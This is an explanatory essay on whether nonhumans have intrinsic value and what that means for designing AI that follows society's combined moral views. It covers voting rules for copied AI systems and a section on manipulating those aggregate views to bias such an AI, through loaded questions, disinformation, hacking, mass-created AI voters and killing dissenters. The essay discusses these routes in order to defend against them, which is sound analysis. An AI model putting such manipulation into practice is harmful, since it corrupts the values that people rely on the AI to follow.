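# The Intrinsic Value of Nonhumans and What It Means for AI Design

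## What it means to value nonhumans for their own sake

Philosophers have long asked which things matter in themselves and which matter only for what they do for something else. Many have answered that only human beings matter in themselves. Environmental ethicists, defenders of animals and some philosophers of art and technology disagree, and have variously proposed adding sentient animals, all living organisms, species, ecosystems, paintings and intelligent machines. Andrea Owe and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, surveyed these proposals in *Nonhuman Value* (2022). To their knowledge, it was the first survey to cover natural and artificial things together. They asked, "In what ways might nonhumans be intrinsically valuable?", using "nonhuman" to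 mean anything, natural or artificial, that is not a human being.

The survey came out of work on artificial intelligence. Owe and Baum had already argued that AI ethics should include the moral value of nonhumans. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that work did not detail the options for valuing them, and the literature on those options was scattered and hard to follow.

### Intrinsic and instrumental value

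Owe and colleagues call something intrinsically valuable if it merits moral consideration for its own sake. Depending on the theory, moral consideration may mean promoting the thing, increasing it or respecting it. Something has extrinsic value if it is valuable for any other reason. The most familiar kind is instrumental value, which a thing has because it advances some other value.

One person may want to save a plant species from extinction because people make a medicine from it. The species then has instrumental value, which it would lose if chemists learned to synthesise the drug. Another person may think the extinction would be bad in itself, whether or not the plant is useful, and so see the species as having intrinsic value. The same plant can have both kinds of value.

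Instrumental value depends on something else being valuable for its own sake. Owe and Baum give an example in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021): sunlight can make electricity, electricity can run AI systems, AI systems can help people lead enjoyable lives, and enjoyable lives, one might suppose, are good in themselves. On that supposition, only the enjoyable lives have intrinsic value. The distinction often makes no practical difference. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a good idea whether one cares about ecosystems for themselves or only about the people who depend on them. But some species could die out with little effect on human welfare, and the case for protecting them rests mainly on their intrinsic value.

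Intrinsic value can belong to an object, such as a chicken or a forest, or to a state of affairs, such as the chicken's suffering or the forest's flourishing, and the survey covers both. Philosophers dispute whether intrinsic value exists in nature regardless of what anyone thinks, or whether people attribute it. The systematic review *Why nature matters* tries to bridge the two positions with a working definition under which a value counts as intrinsic if people justify it without referring to humans as valuers.

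### Anthropocentrism about facts and about value

"Anthropocentrism" means human-centredness, and covers at least two separate beliefs. Ontological anthropocentrism is the belief that humans stand outside nature, or at its centre. Ethical anthropocentrism, as Owe and colleagues use the term, is the belief that only humans are intrinsically valuable.

Historically, the belief that humans stand at the top of the natural order often went together with the belief that only humans matter for their own sake. *Anthropocentrism and Environmental Wellbeing in AI Ethics Standards* (Rigley, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) quotes Aristotle's claim that nature made all animals "specifically for the sake of man", which is a claim about both the order of the world and worth. But a person can hold either belief without the other. A biologist who regards humans as one more primate may still think that only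 human lives matter. Someone may also believe that humans are the summit of creation and think that cruelty wrongs the animal.

Definitions of anthropocentrism as an ethical belief also vary. Mylius, in *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*, lists at least seven uses of the general term, and *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* defines the ethical belief as the view that humans are the "sole or primary" holders of intrinsic value. "Sole" and "primary" are very different claims, and Rigley and colleagues separate them into strong anthropocentrism, in which nonhumans have no intrinsic value, and a moderate form, in which they have some, but less than humans.

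Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh reject only the strong form of anthropocentrism, which denies intrinsic value to everything nonhuman. Granting even one nonhuman thing a little intrinsic value is enough to reject it, so someone who would save one child before a thousand dogs, but who thinks a dog's pain is bad in itself, is not an anthropocentrist in their sense. Rejecting only this form makes their claim easier to defend, but it also means the claim settles very little about how to treat anything in particular.

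### The case against ethical anthropocentrism

The survey contains almost no argument for rejecting ethical anthropocentrism. Owe and colleagues state their belief that it is "a mistake and of grave and potentially catastrophic consequence" and move on to the alternatives. That is fair for a survey, but it is unlikely to persuade a reader who holds the view. The argument appears a year earlier, in Owe and Baum (2021), *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*. Owe's summary of that paper (2021), under the same title, sets it out briefly, and Baum and Owe (2023) restate it in *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*.

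Baum and Owe start from the biological premise that humans are animals and part of nature, a special species but "not supernatural". Anyone who accepts evolution will agree, and the premise rules out ontological anthropocentrism. It does not rule out ethical anthropocentrism, because ancestry does not settle how much a creature matters. Humans could be animals and still be the only animals that count. The premise removes one traditional argument for valuing only humans, but it gives no reason to value anything else.

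The next claim is that some nonhumans share the traits people cite to explain why humans matter. Baum and Owe name the capacity to form preferences, to experience pleasure and pain, and to have a life worth living. If the trait is sentience, the capacity for good and bad experiences, the claim is well supported. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, treat mammals, birds, reptiles and perhaps other groups as sentient. But a critic can choose a different trait, as Kant did when he held that animals exist only as means because they lack self-consciousness. Coghlan and colleagues give two replies. First, suffering seems to matter whether or not the sufferer can reason, which is why torturing a dog and smashing a computer seem so different to most people. Second, some humans, including people with severe mental impairments, also lack rationality, yet surely matter for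 their own sake. A follower of Kant has to exclude these people or say what they have that a dog lacks.

Even if those replies succeed, the argument applies only to things that have the shared traits. Forests and statues, for example, do not feel pain. For things like biodiversity, Owe relies on a separate claim, that there are compelling arguments for valuing what "inherently transcend[s] the human realm". This claim has less support, since the 2022 survey itself reports that philosophers who examined the arguments for the intrinsic value of biodiversity found them weak.

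The remaining premise, on which most of the argument depends, is that species membership alone is no reason to treat the same trait differently. Owe writes that it would "very arguably" be an unfair bias to value something in humans and not value the same thing in nonhumans. If pain is bad in a person because of how it feels, then an equal pain in a pig is bad too, unless being human matters morally in itself. Some philosophers accept that it does. John Passmore, whom Rigley and colleagues quote, wrote: "I treat human interests as paramount. I do not apologise for that fact."

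One can defend Passmore's attitude by comparing it with family loyalty. Parents favour their own children without supposing that those children have rarer qualities than others, and Coghlan and colleagues accept that special relationships create extra duties. But these parents do not think their neighbours' children are worthless. Loyalty to the species can likewise justify giving humans priority, but not giving everything else a value of zero, as the strong form requires.

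Anyone who thinks that humans matter because they can suffer has to accept that other beings that can suffer also matter to some extent. This reasoning does not apply to someone who thinks humans matter simply because they are human, or because they have a trait that no other creature has. That position is coherent, if uncomfortable, so Baum and Owe overstate their case when they write that the intrinsic significance of nonhumans "should not be up for debate".

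### Objections from consequences and from policy

The most serious objection concerns what the premises imply rather than the premises themselves. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review, examines principles such as the philosopher Jonathan Birch's duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings. It argues that if certain principles of this kind are correct, then humanity deserves "radical deprioritization", given recent developments in science and engineering. The essay takes no side between readers who will accept this conclusion and those who may find it absurd enough to reject any principle that implies it.

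One objection to valuing nonhumans for their own sake is that enough of them could outweigh humans. Suppose each human has a value of 1 and each insect has a value of *e*, which can be as small as one likes but is above zero. If values add up, *N* insects outweigh *H* humans whenever *N* is greater than *H*/*e*. Insects are very numerous, and sentient software, if it is possible, would be easy to copy. One can avoid this conclusion by denying that value adds up across individuals in this way, or by holding that no quantity of lesser value outweighs a human life. Someone who rejects ethical anthropocentrism can hold either view, so the objection counts more against particular weightings than against the claim that some nonhumans matter. But Owe and Baum decline to take a position on how to balance humans against nonhumans, which is where the difficulty lies.

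A different reply is that ethical anthropocentrism need not be catastrophic. Kant thought people had indirect duties concerning animals and plants, because needless destruction deprives other humans of things they could use and damages the character of the person who does it. Passmore condemned destroying the natural world on which human freedom depends. A consistent anthropocentrist can therefore oppose deforestation and cruelty. But such protection, like that of the medicinal plant, lasts only as long as the human interest behind it.

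There are also doubts about intrinsic value as a basis for policy, because people disagree about what has it and the concept provides no way to weigh it against other things. An official who wants to save a wetland can point to flood protection without first settling a philosophical dispute. Some researchers propose "relational value", which lies in the relationships between people and nature, to supplement or replace the concepts of intrinsic and instrumental value. Coghlan and colleagues respond to the disagreement by arguing that a disputed moral view can still be correct, and that respecting other people's opinions doesn't require silence when beings with intrinsic value stand to suffer serious harm. They concede that people writing guidelines may sensibly take a more moderate stance to win support. Intrinsic value has already entered international law through the preamble to the Convention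 on Biological Diversity, though the preamble provides no way to weigh a species against jobs. Instrumental arguments will often be enough for policy, but where they aren't, an appeal to intrinsic value is needed.

### How much attention AI ethics gave to nonhumans

Owe and Baum also wanted to know whether people working on AI ethics considered nonhumans at all. For their 2021 paper, they examined four sources. The first was 84 sets of AI ethics principles compiled by Anna Jobin and colleagues. The second was Baum's surveys of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities across many domains. The most useful data were the projects' goals, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's page on the paper. The last two sources were collections of academic essays.

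| Material examined | Total | No attention to nonhumans | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of AI ethics principles | 84 | 76 | 90% |
| Artificial general intelligence projects | 45 | 40 | 89% |
| Chapters in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 44 | 38 | 86% |
| Chapters in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 17 | 13 | 76% |

The two books give dedicated attention to the moral status of AI itself, but no chapter does the same for animals or ecosystems.

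These figures imply that 10 of 61 chapters gave nonhumans some attention. Baum and Owe later reported the figure as "8 of 34 chapters" without explaining the difference. The 2021 numbers are safer to use because they appear both in Owe's summary and on the institute's page. On either count, most chapters left nonhumans out.

Failing to mention nonhumans is weaker evidence of disregard for them than denying that they matter for their own sake. Owe counts both as failures, because she defines moral consideration as actively valuing nonhumans for their own sake. Coghlan and colleagues note, however, that nobody should expect guidelines about children or medical patients to cover animals. A project that hopes to build a general intelligence can't use that excuse for leaving them out.

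The companion study on sustainability is more telling, because one might expect work on that subject to consider nonhumans. In September 2021 Owe and Baum searched Google Scholar for "sustainability" paired with "artificial intelligence" and then with "AI", and took the first ten pages of results from each search. Removing duplicates reduced the 200 results to 153. They could not access 11 of those and judged another 60 irrelevant, which left 82 publications, 66 of them on environmental sustainability. They found that 56 of the 82 placed intrinsic value on humans only, 10 placed it on humans and nonhumans, and 16 were too ambiguous to classify. For most publications they read the abstract and introduction and skimmed the rest, so they may have missed passing remarks about other species.

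All this describes the field in 2021. Research papers on animals were just as scarce: *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) counts five AI ethics papers that took animals into account and argued for widening the field's moral scope, one of them by Owe and Baum. A later, larger count by Rigley and colleagues found concern for nonhumans in 26% of 146 AI ethics standards, against roughly 10% of the principles in the 2021 audit. But they counted a mention anywhere in the text, and they included practical concerns, such as whether a self-driving car can cope with different landscapes. The higher figure also isn't evidence of progress since the audit, because their standards date from 2011 to 2021 and draw on the same collection by Jobin and colleagues. Among the standards with a list of core principles, 69% had a principle about human benefit or respect, and 20% mentioned nonhumans anywhere in the principles.

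There is no comparable count for the years since, but there are examples. Coghlan and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that only a tiny number of the hundreds of existing guidelines consider effects on animals, and that those of Microsoft, Google and the G20 governments do not. They also found that the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, includes risks to "non-human welfare" among its examples of systemic risks that companies should look for.

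### How the survey sorts theories of nonhuman value

Owe and colleagues use two distinctions to organise views on which nonhumans deserve more attention and why. The first is between subject-based and object-based theories. Subject-based theories derive what should be done from the views of some group of moral subjects, meaning beings capable of holding moral views. Democracy, for example, combines citizens' views by voting. In object-based theories, something is valuable regardless of what anyone thinks of it. A follower of Jeremy Bentham, for instance, may say that suffering is bad and that anybody who disagrees is mistaken. This theory is object-based even though suffering is a subjective experience, because it does not depend on anyone's moral opinions. The second distinction is between natural and artificial things.

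| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject-based** | Animals that may hold moral views; nature that people value for itself | AI systems that may hold moral views; robots and artworks that people value for themselves |
| **Object-based** | Life, wellbeing, species, ecosystems, diversity and beauty in nature | The same things where humans have made them, such as digital life or the beauty of a painting |

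Neither the subject/object distinction nor the natural/artificial one is sharp, as the survey acknowledges. Anyone who defends an object-based theory is a moral subject expressing a view, and a citizen who votes on the conviction that suffering is bad in itself brings an object-based theory into a subject-based procedure. One can even treat the satisfaction of people's moral views as a kind of object. The survey calls the natural/artificial division an "organizing convenience", because a computer consists of the same elements as a tree and obeys the same physical laws, and human activity has altered much of what people call the natural environment. Some theories fit the scheme badly. Virtue ethics, which values traits of character, belongs on neither side of the subject/object distinction, and omnism, the survey's name for the view that more or less everything has intrinsic value, makes the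 natural/artificial distinction unnecessary.

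## Theories that start from the views of moral subjects, and AI built on them

Owe and colleagues find two layers of value in any subject-based theory. The lower layer is the satisfaction of the subjects' moral views, whatever those views are, just as the candidate with the most votes wins an election even if that candidate is evil by some outside standard. The upper layer consists of the things the subjects value. If one subject values ecosystems for their own sake and another values handkerchiefs for their own sake, both gain some moral status, and nobody has to show that handkerchiefs deserve it.

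One can say that the handkerchiefs then have intrinsic value, because the theory adopts the voter's own valuation, or only extrinsic value, because they matter through the voter's attitude. Owe and colleagues accept either reading. Under both, the handkerchiefs lose their status if the voter stops caring about them.

Nonhumans can matter in these theories either as moral subjects or as things that moral subjects value. If a chimpanzee counts as a moral subject, satisfying its views is good in itself, which is not quite the same as the chimpanzee being good in itself. If only humans count as moral subjects, the chimpanzee matters to the extent that humans value chimpanzees.

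### Which nonhumans could count as subjects

Democracies usually give the vote to beings that are conscious, can reason about morality well enough, can communicate their views and belong to the community in good standing. These criteria exclude children, foreigners and future generations as well as animals. Foreigners have moral views, so some of the criteria concern membership rather than the capacity for morality.

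More research exists on animals than on other nonhumans. Owe and colleagues cite studies in which animals had preferences resembling human ones and behaved in ways that suggest fairness, empathy, trust and reciprocity. Whether these traits make an animal a moral subject depends on how the term is defined, because an animal can share food without holding any opinion about sharing. A theory that requires only preferences will include many species, while one that requires moral reasoning may include only humans.

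Some philosophers hold that every living organism has conation, an innate inclination to continue to exist and pursue its own good. One could treat that inclination as the organism's moral view, which would make trees and bacteria moral subjects. But an oak cannot disagree with whoever speaks for it, so in practice the approach would rest on a human theory about what is good for oaks rather than on the oak's own view.

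Intelligent extraterrestrials, if they exist, would have a stronger claim than oaks. Humans are a young species by astronomical standards, so another intelligent species would probably be older and might reason about morality better than we do. Unlike a cow, it might also be able to tell us its views.

To have a moral say, an AI would need some capacity for moral reasoning. In 2022 Owe and colleagues wrote that AI systems struggled with it. Today's chatbots argue fluently about ethics, so reasoning and communication are no longer the obvious obstacles. It is still unclear whether any AI is conscious or holds the views it states. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) reports three criteria that the legal scholar F. P. Hubbard proposed for giving an AI legal standing: complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits. Baum thinks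 the requirements for a moral say should be less strict, since a legal person must also be able to function in court. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid the question by never building machines that merit a say, but that could mean giving up some of the most capable ones.

AI also differs from every other candidate in that people choose what it will value. If a company builds an AI to favour some policy and the AI votes for that policy, the company in effect gets an extra vote.

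### What people say they value

If only humans have a say, how nonhumans are treated depends on human opinion. For animals, the best evidence of that opinion comes from one survey question. Johansson-Stenman (2018), in *Animal Welfare and Social Decisions*, asked a representative sample of 1,072 people in Sweden how much weight public decisions should give to the suffering of an animal, such as a cow, compared with the same amount of human suffering. Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, asked 1,526 people in France the same question in July 2023.

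| Weight for the animal's suffering | Sweden | France |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| None in itself, but count the distress of people who care | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Much less than human suffering | 13.2% | 12.3% |
| Somewhat less | 30.3% | 17.6% |
| Equal | 49.3% | 41.6% |
| More | 3.2% | 21.6% |

In Sweden, 4% gave animal welfare no intrinsic value, 43.5% gave it less than human welfare, 49.3% gave it the same and 3.2% gave it more. Hardly anyone in Sweden or France was an ethical anthropocentrist in the survey's sense. In France, 21.6% gave animal welfare more value than human welfare, a figure Espinosa and Treich call implausible. They suggest that some respondents wanted to signal strong concern, or thought that animals currently suffer more than humans.

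The answers also don't show how much respondents think cows suffer, or whether they object to killing them. The question stipulates equal amounts of suffering, so a respondent can answer "equal" and still believe that a cow's worst day is much milder than a person's. The question doesn't cover killing, so someone who wants cows to be raised painlessly and then slaughtered for beef can give the same answer as a vegan.

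Two surveys found that 82% of adults in Ohio and 81% of adults across the United States believed wildlife has intrinsic value. The researchers wrote in The Conversation's *Does nature have value beyond what it provides humans?* that the belief was common among rural and urban residents, rich and poor, hunters and non-hunters. They also asked why a society that believes this goes on destroying habitats. One explanation is that people can agree that wildlife has intrinsic value without giving anything up for it, so their agreement does not show how much they would be willing to give up.

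There is much less evidence on artificial things. Owe and colleagues found only a small, recent literature on robots. Support for robot rights was mixed, and strongest for a right not to be treated cruelly. People valued robots more if they were highly empathetic or if the robot seemed capable of emotion. Children placed robots somewhere between inanimate objects and living beings. The survey found no empirical study of art that used the philosophers' concept of intrinsic value.

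Surveys about AI have improved since then. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults, a nationally representative sample, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked respondents how people should treat an AI if they were confident that it had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. Both groups were divided on whether to protect such an AI's welfare for its own sake. Support for protecting it was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Autonomy and civil and political rights, including the vote, were among the least popular proposals. So even when people assume that an AI can feel, they are reluctant to make it one of the subjects whose views count.

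### Why designers cannot leave the choice to the AI

This matters for AI because many researchers want to build systems that act on the combined moral views of society, an approach Baum calls social choice ethics. One version is "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they were as smart as it is. Another is "bottom-up ethics", in which an AI learns morality by interacting with others, somewhat as a child does. Social choice ethics appeals partly on grounds of fairness, since a few programmers should not impose their ethics on everyone else, and partly because programmers may prefer not to think about ethics.

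Baum argues that they have to think about it anyway, because society has no single combined view for an AI to find. What the AI finds depends on three decisions:

- **Standing:** whose views count?
- **Measurement:** how does the AI learn what those views are?
- **Aggregation:** how does it combine them into one view to act on?

An AI cannot consult society to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, because it would need those answers before it could consult anyone. Democracies face the same circularity when they decide who may vote on extending the vote. American women, for example, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Designers therefore have to make these decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation before the AI starts.

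The argument is sound, but it concerns only the starting point. Those men changed the rules they started with, and an AI could revise its rules too. If every reasonable starting point led to the same values, the designers' choice would hardly matter. Some AI theorists do expect superintelligent beings to converge in this way, but Seth Baum replies that nobody can count on it. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, arguing that combining people's preferences moves the moral decisions somewhere less visible but does not remove them.

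Baum and Slavkovik also apply the point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones those people prefer. They regard this as social choice, though developers seldom describe it that way. The people giving feedback have standing in such a system, but a cow has it only if one of them thinks of her.

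### The farm robot

Baum uses an example from farming to show why standing matters. Robots may well take over factory-farm work because it is dangerous, unpleasant and repetitive. A robot that learned its values only from people could continue the present treatment of livestock, or make it worse if the callousness of farm managers replaced the empathy of the farmhands who used to do the work. A robot that learned from both people and livestock might find ways to keep up the supply of meat and milk while ending most of the abuse. If it could not do both, it might accept a smaller supply, and in the extreme case it might conclude that the animals should go free.

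The Swedish and French answers suggest that measurement can matter as much as standing does in the example. A robot that learned from questionnaires would find that about half of Swedes give a cow's suffering the same weight as a human's. One that learned from farm managers' instructions, or from what shoppers buy, would find something very different, even though only people have standing in all three cases.

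Even people's views are hard to measure. Baum describes an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A self-driving car that copies her driving will speed, while one that drives as she thinks she should will save energy, and either could be said to follow her true view. Studies of how much people discount the future also disagree. A review of 41 studies found annual rates from minus 6%, at which future gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which future gains count for nothing. Wording matters too. Owe and colleagues observe that a person may value a pig less when she thinks of it as "pork" than when she thinks of it as "Wilbur".

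Survey results on sentient AI conflict in a similar way. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023, and according to *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. When Dreksler and colleagues asked about a government ban in 2024, only 31% of the public supported one. An AI required to follow public opinion on this would do opposite things depending on which survey its designers used.

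### Speaking for cows and for the unborn

A cow cannot answer questions about her views. An AI could observe her behaviour or scan her brain, but it would then have to interpret the results, and its designers do not know what it is like to be a cow. It is easy to infer that a chicken does not enjoy being in a cramped cage. But no amount of observation will show whether a chicken would accept a shorter life in exchange for a better one, or whether it has any view on how much the farmer's livelihood should count.

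An AI cannot observe or scan future generations because they do not exist yet, and its decisions may affect who comes to exist. Baum imagines a superintelligent AI that serves humanity as it is now, and supposes that humanity would prefer not to become technologically enhanced "posthumans". Posthumans may never exist if they have no standing, but giving them standing means counting their wish to exist against the wishes of people who are alive.

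Baum suggests that the only alternative may be a proxy, someone available who states the views that the absent being would hold. Absentee voters use proxies, and some political theorists have proposed representatives for future generations. But an absentee voter picks the proxy and can complain afterwards, while a cow can do neither. A farmer, a vet and an animal-rights campaigner would each speak for her differently, and there is no record of her real opinion to check them against.

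The designer must also decide how many votes a proxy gets. A representative of future generations who casts one vote for each person who may yet live will outvote everyone now alive, but if the representative has only one vote, billions of people must share it. Baum calls such questions difficult but "familiar and tractable", which seems optimistic when nobody can ever confirm the views of those being represented.

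### Adding up the views, and the problem of copies

Combining people's views can fail even when each view is measured perfectly. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara rank three ways of keeping cattle. Ann ranks pens first, then barns, then pasture. Ben ranks barns first, then pasture, then pens. Cara ranks pasture first, then pens, then barns. By two votes to one, the group prefers pens to barns, barns to pasture, and pasture to pens, so every option loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem, now called Condorcet's paradox, in 1785. Counting how strongly each person feels could resolve this, but it requires a common scale for Ann's feelings and Ben's, and, if cattle have standing, for the cow's. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything else, and a common scale distorts those values.

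Aggregation is harder still because anyone with enough hardware can copy an AI many times. Bacteria also outnumber humans, but Baum points out that only AI could combine huge numbers with a mind as sophisticated as ours. Suppose a community of 100 people and 1,000 copies of one AI must choose between plans A and B. Ninety people want A, while the other ten and all the copies want B.

| Rule | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
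|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person and per copy | 90 | 1,010 | B wins |
| One vote per distinct view | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| One vote per person, one for all the copies together | 90 | 11 | A wins |

If each copy gets one vote, then even if all 100 people wanted A, 101 copies could outvote them, so whoever can afford the most hardware decides. The rule counts 1,000 runs of the same software as 1,000 separate judgements.

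Giving each distinct view one vote removes the advantage of copying, but it also ignores how many people hold each view. Ninety supporters of A count no more than one, and any choice between two plans ends in a tie as long as each has at least one supporter. If a view is defined more finely, as the whole moral outlook behind a vote, ninety people who share an outlook get one vote, while ten people with ten different outlooks get ten. The owner of the AI could also adjust each copy slightly and claim 1,000 distinct views.

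The last rule in the table produces the result most people would probably want, but it treats humans and AIs unequally. Ninety people who agree keep ninety votes, while 1,000 copies that agree get one. If each copy is a separate moral subject, perhaps with different experiences since the copying, then 999 of them have lost their votes because there are so many of them. Baum compares disenfranchising AIs on such grounds to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority. The comparison is limited because AIs, unlike people, could be mass-produced to win an election. Weighting votes by cognitive sophistication would keep bacteria from outvoting humans, but it would also give a sufficiently advanced AI more votes than a human. In 2022, Owe and colleagues cited research that acknowledged the problem, but they still saw a need for proposals to solve it.

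### Manipulating the views that an AI follows

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that anyone who wants to control such an AI can try to manipulate the aggregate views it is built on. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or group voters as politicians do when they gerrymander electoral districts. Outsiders can hack the system, spread disinformation or create AI voters. If many of those voters are copies of one system, a single cyberattack could change all their votes, and Baum suggests that this vulnerability may be a reason to deny them standing.

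His most extreme case is murder. Suppose an AI must follow the combined values of everyone alive, and someone kills everyone who disagrees with him. The AI would then correctly find that society shares the killer's values. It would detect nothing wrong under its rules, because they give the dead no standing.

Past killing already has this effect. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to place more intrinsic value on nonhumans and future generations than other populations, and that without genocide they would form a much larger share of humanity. An AI that polls people alive today would therefore give nonhumans less weight than it would have without the genocide.

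Baum uses "manipulation" broadly, for any action that shifts the outcome in the direction the actor wants, and not all manipulation in this sense is bad. For example, the campaign for women's suffrage changed who had standing, and teaching ethics changes what students value. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and they cannot get it from society's combined views, because the influence changes those views.

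At the time, Baum found few working AI systems built on social choice, most of them for research, so he recommends monitoring the technology and preparing countermeasures. He also suggests a hybrid AI that mainly maximises the total wellbeing that sentient beings experience, but follows people's views where doing so sacrifices little wellbeing. This would limit the damage a rigged vote could do. But the designers would have to defend their choice of wellbeing to people who value something else, and Baum concedes that someone could manipulate this standard too, by altering how much sentient beings can feel.

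## Theories that locate value in things themselves

An AI built to promote wellbeing, regardless of what people think of it, would rest on an object-based theory. Owe and colleagues discuss seven objects that philosophers have proposed as intrinsically valuable: life, wellbeing, species, ecosystems, diversity, aesthetic quality and, most broadly, everything. Most of these theories come from environmental ethics, and few of their defenders have asked whether their arguments also apply to things people make.

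Suppose a university server has run a simulated world for ten years. Small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for memory and processor time. Nobody wrote the programs that run there now. Some are parasites on the code of others, and thousands of distinct lineages have appeared. The researchers lost interest long ago and kept no backup, and a technician is about to switch the server off to save electricity. Would switching it off destroy anything valuable in itself?

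### Life

Biocentrists think that every living thing is valuable for its own sake. The best-known version of this view, in Paul Taylor's *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981), rests on conation, or goal-directed striving. A plant grows towards light, repairs damage and sets seed, so things can go well or badly for it. A bulldozer that crushes a tree's roots harms the tree even though the tree feels nothing. Taylor concludes that each organism has a good of its own, which people can respect for its own sake.

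Taylor also claims that all organisms have equal worth. People usually rank themselves higher because they can reason, but other organisms have abilities that humans lack. The university course notes *Paul Taylor* mention trees that live for thousands of years and sponges that regenerate after going through a blender. On this argument, people who rate mathematics above tree-climbing are judging monkeys by what is good in a human life.

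The biocentrist argument is weak where it moves from having a good of one's own to mattering morally. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) point out that HIV also has a good of its own. Nobody thinks that doctors should give it any weight. Biocentrists tend to respond by asking why humans should be worth more than other species, but even if every argument for human superiority fails, that doesn't show that a virus has value.

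Other critics say that nobody could live by Taylor's theory. Gene Spitler objected that it makes killing a wildflower as bad as killing a person, and J. Baird Callicott objected that living at all means exploiting other living things. Taylor replied to Spitler in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983) that the outlook is reasonable and that people can adopt it. His theory partly answers the objection because its duty not to harm organisms is only *prima facie*, so a stronger duty can override it. A hungry person may then eat a carrot. But if each carrot is worth as much as the person, it is hard to see why the person's claim should take priority, especially when feeding the person takes thousands of carrots. Lombardi (1983), in *Inherent Worth, Respect, and Rights*, gives up equality, arguing that organisms with different capacities have different levels of worth and that only humans need have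 rights. People could live by this theory, but it requires the kind of ranking that Taylor thought humans always make in their own favour.

Whether any of this applies to the server depends on why life matters. Taylor wants people to leave wild creatures alone, and if their value comes from being wild, programs on a university machine have none. If it comes from conation, or striving, it doesn't matter how the programs originated. Opponents of biocentrism have long argued that it leads to the absurd conclusion that machines have value too, since cars need oil just as plants need water, and a heat-seeking missile pursues a goal. Biocentrists reply that the need for oil is the driver's, not the car's, because an artefact's good derives from that of whoever makes or uses it.

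That reply works for cars, but less well for programs that evolved. A program that has evolved to be good at seizing memory serves no researcher's purpose by doing so. If the programs are alive, a biocentrist who relies on conation may therefore have to count the shutdown as thousands of deaths. NASA's definition of life would exclude them because it covers only chemical systems. But Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) note in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* that no definition is generally accepted, and that even a computer virus reproduces with variations.

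### Wellbeing

A follower of Bentham would ask whether the programs can suffer. On the hedonistic account, wellbeing consists of good and bad experiences, and equal experiences count equally whoever has them. This offers a way to compare species. In an example from Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, if a dog can feel about half as much pleasure and pain as a person, its interests get about half the weight, and if an oyster feels nothing, its interests get none. Which animals feel anything is a scientific question, and the accepted answer changes. Britain, for example, extended its animal welfare law to octopuses, crabs and their relatives after a review of the evidence that they feel pain.

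The philosopher David Chalmers tests the hedonistic account with a being he calls Spock, who perceives, thinks and plans consciously but never feels pleasure or pain. Killing Spock for convenience seems to wrong him, yet on this account he has nothing to lose. A hedonist can accept that Spock has nothing to lose or doubt that such a being is possible. Others prefer an "objective list" of things that make a life good, including pleasure, knowledge, friendship, play and achievement. Many animals have some of these. Coeckelbergh and the philosopher David Gunkel have warned that a definition of wellbeing modelled on human lives can remain human-centred even when applied to every species.

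For a hedonist, what people owe a machine depends on whether it feels, and nobody knows how to establish that. If machines do feel, some might feel more intensely than any human, and mass-producing them would raise the same problem for counting welfare that copying them raises for counting votes. The objective list raises another problem, because an AI could surpass every human in knowledge and achievement without feeling anything. Some versions of the list also include functioning well, which would mean that a hammer has wellbeing. Limiting the list to beings that feel brings back the question of whether machines feel, while limiting it to living things brings back the biocentrist's question about machines. Given this uncertainty, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend not building AIs when it is unclear whether they would deserve the consideration owed to humans.

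The programs on the server are tiny and give no sign of feeling anything, so a hedonist would let the technician proceed. If the programs did feel, the hedonist would need to know whether their existence was pleasant, since ending a miserable world would be an improvement.

### Species

For Taylor, the last member of a species is worth as much as the millionth member of a common one. Many conservationists find that hard to accept, and Holmes Rolston, a philosopher and theologian, argues that species have value of their own. He observes that organisms sacrifice themselves to reproduce their kind, and infers that a species has something like an organism's drive to continue. Each species also has a unique evolutionary history, and its extinction prevents whatever might have evolved from it. Rolston thinks it would be wrong to wipe out a rare butterfly just to raise the price of specimens that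 collectors already own.

Taylor would reply that a species has no good apart from the good of its members, because only individuals are alive. Rolston can concede that a species is not an organism and still point to the loss of the lineage, which no single butterfly's death explains. It is also unclear what counts as a species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity Preservation* describes a review of 89 studies, which found that defining species by common ancestry rather than by other criteria raised the number of species by nearly half, and by 87% for mammals. If each species has value as a species, biologists could nearly double the number of valuable mammal species by changing the definition.

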